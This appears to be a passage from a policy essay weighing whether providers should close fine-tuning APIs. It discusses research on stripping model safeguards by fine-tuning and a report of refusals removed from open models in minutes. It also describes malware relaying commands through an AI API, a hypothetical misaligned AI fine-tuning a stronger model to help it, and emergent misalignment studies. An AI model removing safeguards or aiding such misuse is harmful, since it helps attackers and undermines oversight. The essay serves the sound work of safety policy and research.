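Murphy and colleagues argue that nobody has yet found safeguards that reliably survive fine-tuning. They advise companies to test what a fine-tunable model can do before releasing it, assuming that customers will be able to remove all its safeguards, and then to make a formal case that the model couldn't be used to cause severe harm even without safeguards.

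A provider can usually cite a model's refusals and the filters around it as evidence of safety. Under this rule, it would instead remove the refusals and have experts test how much the model helps with, for example, a cyberattack. If the model helps no more than a search engine or a weaker model would, the provider can offer fine-tuning. If it gives serious help, the provider should not offer fine-tuning to the public, however well the ordinary version refuses.

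The rule suits the threat Murphy and colleagues study, which is misuse by the developer. One unusual attacker they include is a misaligned AI system with limited abilities that fine-tunes a much stronger, well-behaved model to help it. A test of dangerous abilities would cover that case too, since the danger comes from what the stronger model can do.

Testing a model for advanced abilities covers planted behavior less well. A model doesn't need such abilities to slander a politician or insert a bad web address, so a model that passes the test could still mislead an application's users. Withdrawing fine-tuning wouldn't fully solve this problem either. Pelrine and colleagues produced politically slanted answers just by giving an assistant biased instructions, and no provider could sell a useful API without letting developers write instructions.

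The rule also depends on evaluators finding what a determined attacker would find. Evaluators may underestimate a model because they prompt it poorly or don't give it the right tools, and a provider that wants to sell fine-tuning has an incentive to stop testing early.

### What honest customers lose

In April 2024, OpenAI said that thousands of organizations had fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through its API. They trained models to write better code in a particular language, summarize text in a fixed format or adapt content to a user's behavior. The job site Indeed, for example, used a fine-tuned model to send job seekers personalized recommendations.

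A tuned model can also be cheaper to run. A developer can train it on more examples than fit in a single prompt, and then doesn't have to send them with every request. OpenAI's claim that prompting is now cheaper may be true for most customers, but is less likely to be true for one that would have to send a long set of examples millions of times a day.

Some customers disagree that prompts are good enough. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a developer who uses a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters says that a prompt with retrieved documents doesn't produce a consistent personality. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) argues more broadly that the large labs make their models less general by training them for a few uses and for the labs' own harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). If so, customers with unusual needs are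 losing fine-tuning while their need for it is growing.

These are individual opinions, and Sawers also quotes people in the industry who think most teams can do without fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, calls it too expensive, risky and slow compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize says a few companies are training models more than ever, while everyone else improves the software around them. Those few companies have machine-learning staff and their own computing clusters, so they can train open models without OpenAI. The customers most affected are probably smaller ones that had built a product on a tuned model and can't easily train another.

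Their next choice also affects safety. Some will write longer prompts for a newer closed model, which keeps the provider's refusals and filters in place. Others will fine-tune an open model and run it themselves, with no provider to screen the training file or filter the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals, so a developer who doesn't test the result could end up with a less safe application than before.

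### Open models can lose their refusals anyway

If attackers can remove the refusals from an open model, closing a fine-tuning API may inconvenience honest customers without stopping them. For *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a 2026 Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, reporters used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Altered versions of open models then responded to prompts about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation.

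The tool's creator said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The download figure doesn't show how many people used the models, since one person or automated system can download a model repeatedly. It also doesn't show what they used them for, and many may only want fewer unnecessary refusals. But a figure this large does show that the altered models are easy to obtain.

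An attacker may prefer an open model even if a fine-tuning API is available, because the API requires an account and a means of payment and gives the provider a record of the attack. Running an open model on their own computer leaves no such record. The API is worth the added risk only if its model is noticeably more capable.

The value of restricting fine-tuning thus depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The Financial Times says open models have historically narrowed the gap with leading closed models within six to 12 months, though it doesn't say how the gap was measured. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the models that OpenAI still let customers tune in May 2026, date from April 2025. If the usual lag held, open models caught up with them between October 2025 and April 2026, before OpenAI announced the closure. The objection is therefore a good one for those models, because by then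 a capable attacker could probably get as much from an altered open model.

The eventual arrival of equally capable open models is a weak objection to keeping newer models out of fine-tuning services. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. If Anthropic had let any customer fine-tune that model, attackers could have removed its refusals and used those abilities six to 12 months before an equally capable open model appeared. A delay of that length gives software companies time to fix vulnerabilities and governments time to prepare for other dangers.

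Open models may be further behind closed ones in dangerous abilities, such as those in biology, than their general test scores suggest, because some developers take precautions before release. OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data of its open gpt-oss models, and a person close to Meta told the Financial Times that Meta doesn't release models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago doubts that removing the data makes a model safe, and warns that it may make the model worse at noticing malicious requests. A provider deciding whether to offer fine-tuning should therefore compare its model with the best altered open model on dangerous tasks. It would have to repeat the comparison as open models improve, and could offer fine-tuning once its model no longer gave an attacker any advantage.

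### Misuse outside the laboratory

Pelrine, Murphy and their colleagues attacked fine-tuning services in experiments, which prove that such attacks are possible but don't show how often criminals attempt them.

The best-documented real case involves a different function, the Assistants API. In November 2025, Microsoft's incident response team described malware it called SesameOp, which it had found that July while investigating a break-in. The malware used the API to relay commands from the attackers and send back results, so that its traffic passed through a service many companies trust. OpenAI disabled the account and the API key that Microsoft had traced to the attackers.

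The attackers used OpenAI's servers to store and relay messages. They didn't need the model to write anything harmful, so refusals and output classifiers would not have stopped them. Microsoft said the malware used built-in features of the API and did not exploit a vulnerability in it. The case supports monitoring how accounts use an API's storage and messaging features, but it provides little evidence about whether customers should be able to fine-tune models. Many other online services can also relay messages, so closing this channel would mostly lead attackers to use another.

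One case of this kind is very little evidence for a decision that affects thousands of businesses. The lack of others has at least two possible explanations. Criminals may rarely attack fine-tuning services because they find jailbreaks and altered open models easier. Or providers may find malicious jobs without publicizing them, and miss others altogether. Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth because only the providers have the training files and account records.

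Providers could reduce this uncertainty without exposing customers' data by publishing how many fine-tuning jobs they receive, how many they block, and how many of those blocks a human reviewer confirms as malicious. Even a rough figure for malicious jobs is now a guess, and these counts would give a lower limit, though they would miss undetected attacks.

### Why researchers need the same functions

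Closing a function to the public also closes it to people who look for flaws. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that an auditor who can only send prompts can't examine a model rigorously. Such an auditor may get no harmful answers only because they didn't find the right prompt, while one who can fine-tune the model may bring out dangerous abilities that its refusals hide.

Several of the most informative safety studies of commercial models needed a fine-tuning API. Betley and colleagues used one to discover emergent misalignment, and Dubiński and colleagues used one to show that this misalignment can depend on context. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues used fine-tuning APIs to extract memorized passages of books, and Egler and colleagues used one to test their auditing agent.

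Open models can't fully replace commercial ones in this research. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but not in seven of the 12 open models they tested, so a researcher with access to only those seven might have concluded that it doesn't exist. Outsiders can no longer repeat the original experiment through OpenAI's API, because OpenAI has stopped offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o.

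Public access also let these researchers choose their own questions. A provider that replaced it with a program for selected researchers could turn down a project because the result might embarrass the company. It could also restrict what the researchers publish.

### Access for known customers

A provider can offer different functions to different users. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes an approach in which developers control how people use an AI system, partly through the software and partly through rules and procedures. An API is one example because it lets people use a model without having its weights. A provider can also limit riskier functions to people whose identity and purpose it has checked.

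OpenAI and Microsoft have both closed fine-tuning to new customers while letting existing ones continue. This is easy to administer and causes less disruption, but it is a poor security check because it admits a customer who trained a harmful model last year and excludes a hospital with a good reason to start today. Checking the organization's identity would be more useful. An attacker would find it harder to return under a new name after a ban, and investigators would know whom to contact.

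A provider can apply stricter checks to more dangerous functions. Ordinary customers could fine-tune models that are no more dangerous than the best open ones, subject to screening and testing. For a stronger model, the provider could require a verified organization, a stated purpose and a human review of the training file. Researchers could get fine-tuning access to the newest models under an agreement that only their own team may use the results. Their work requires harmful training data, so the provider would need to exempt them from screening that automatically rejects it, while keeping records of what they train.

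Log-probabilities need less protection. A provider that refuses to combine them with logit bias by default could enable the combination for auditors on request.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act, creates some pressure for outside access. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safety measures, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. With a version that never learned to refuse, evaluators can measure dangerous abilities without fine-tuning the model themselves. They can't use it to study how a customer's training data changes the model, so this access wouldn't have been enough for the work on emergent misalignment or on detecting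 malicious fine-tuning jobs.

Criminals can get around identity checks by stealing a verified customer's API key, and an employee can misuse an employer's account. Like a ban, verification also doesn't stop third parties who have no account with the provider, so for function calling it helps much less than restricting what the connected software is allowed to do.
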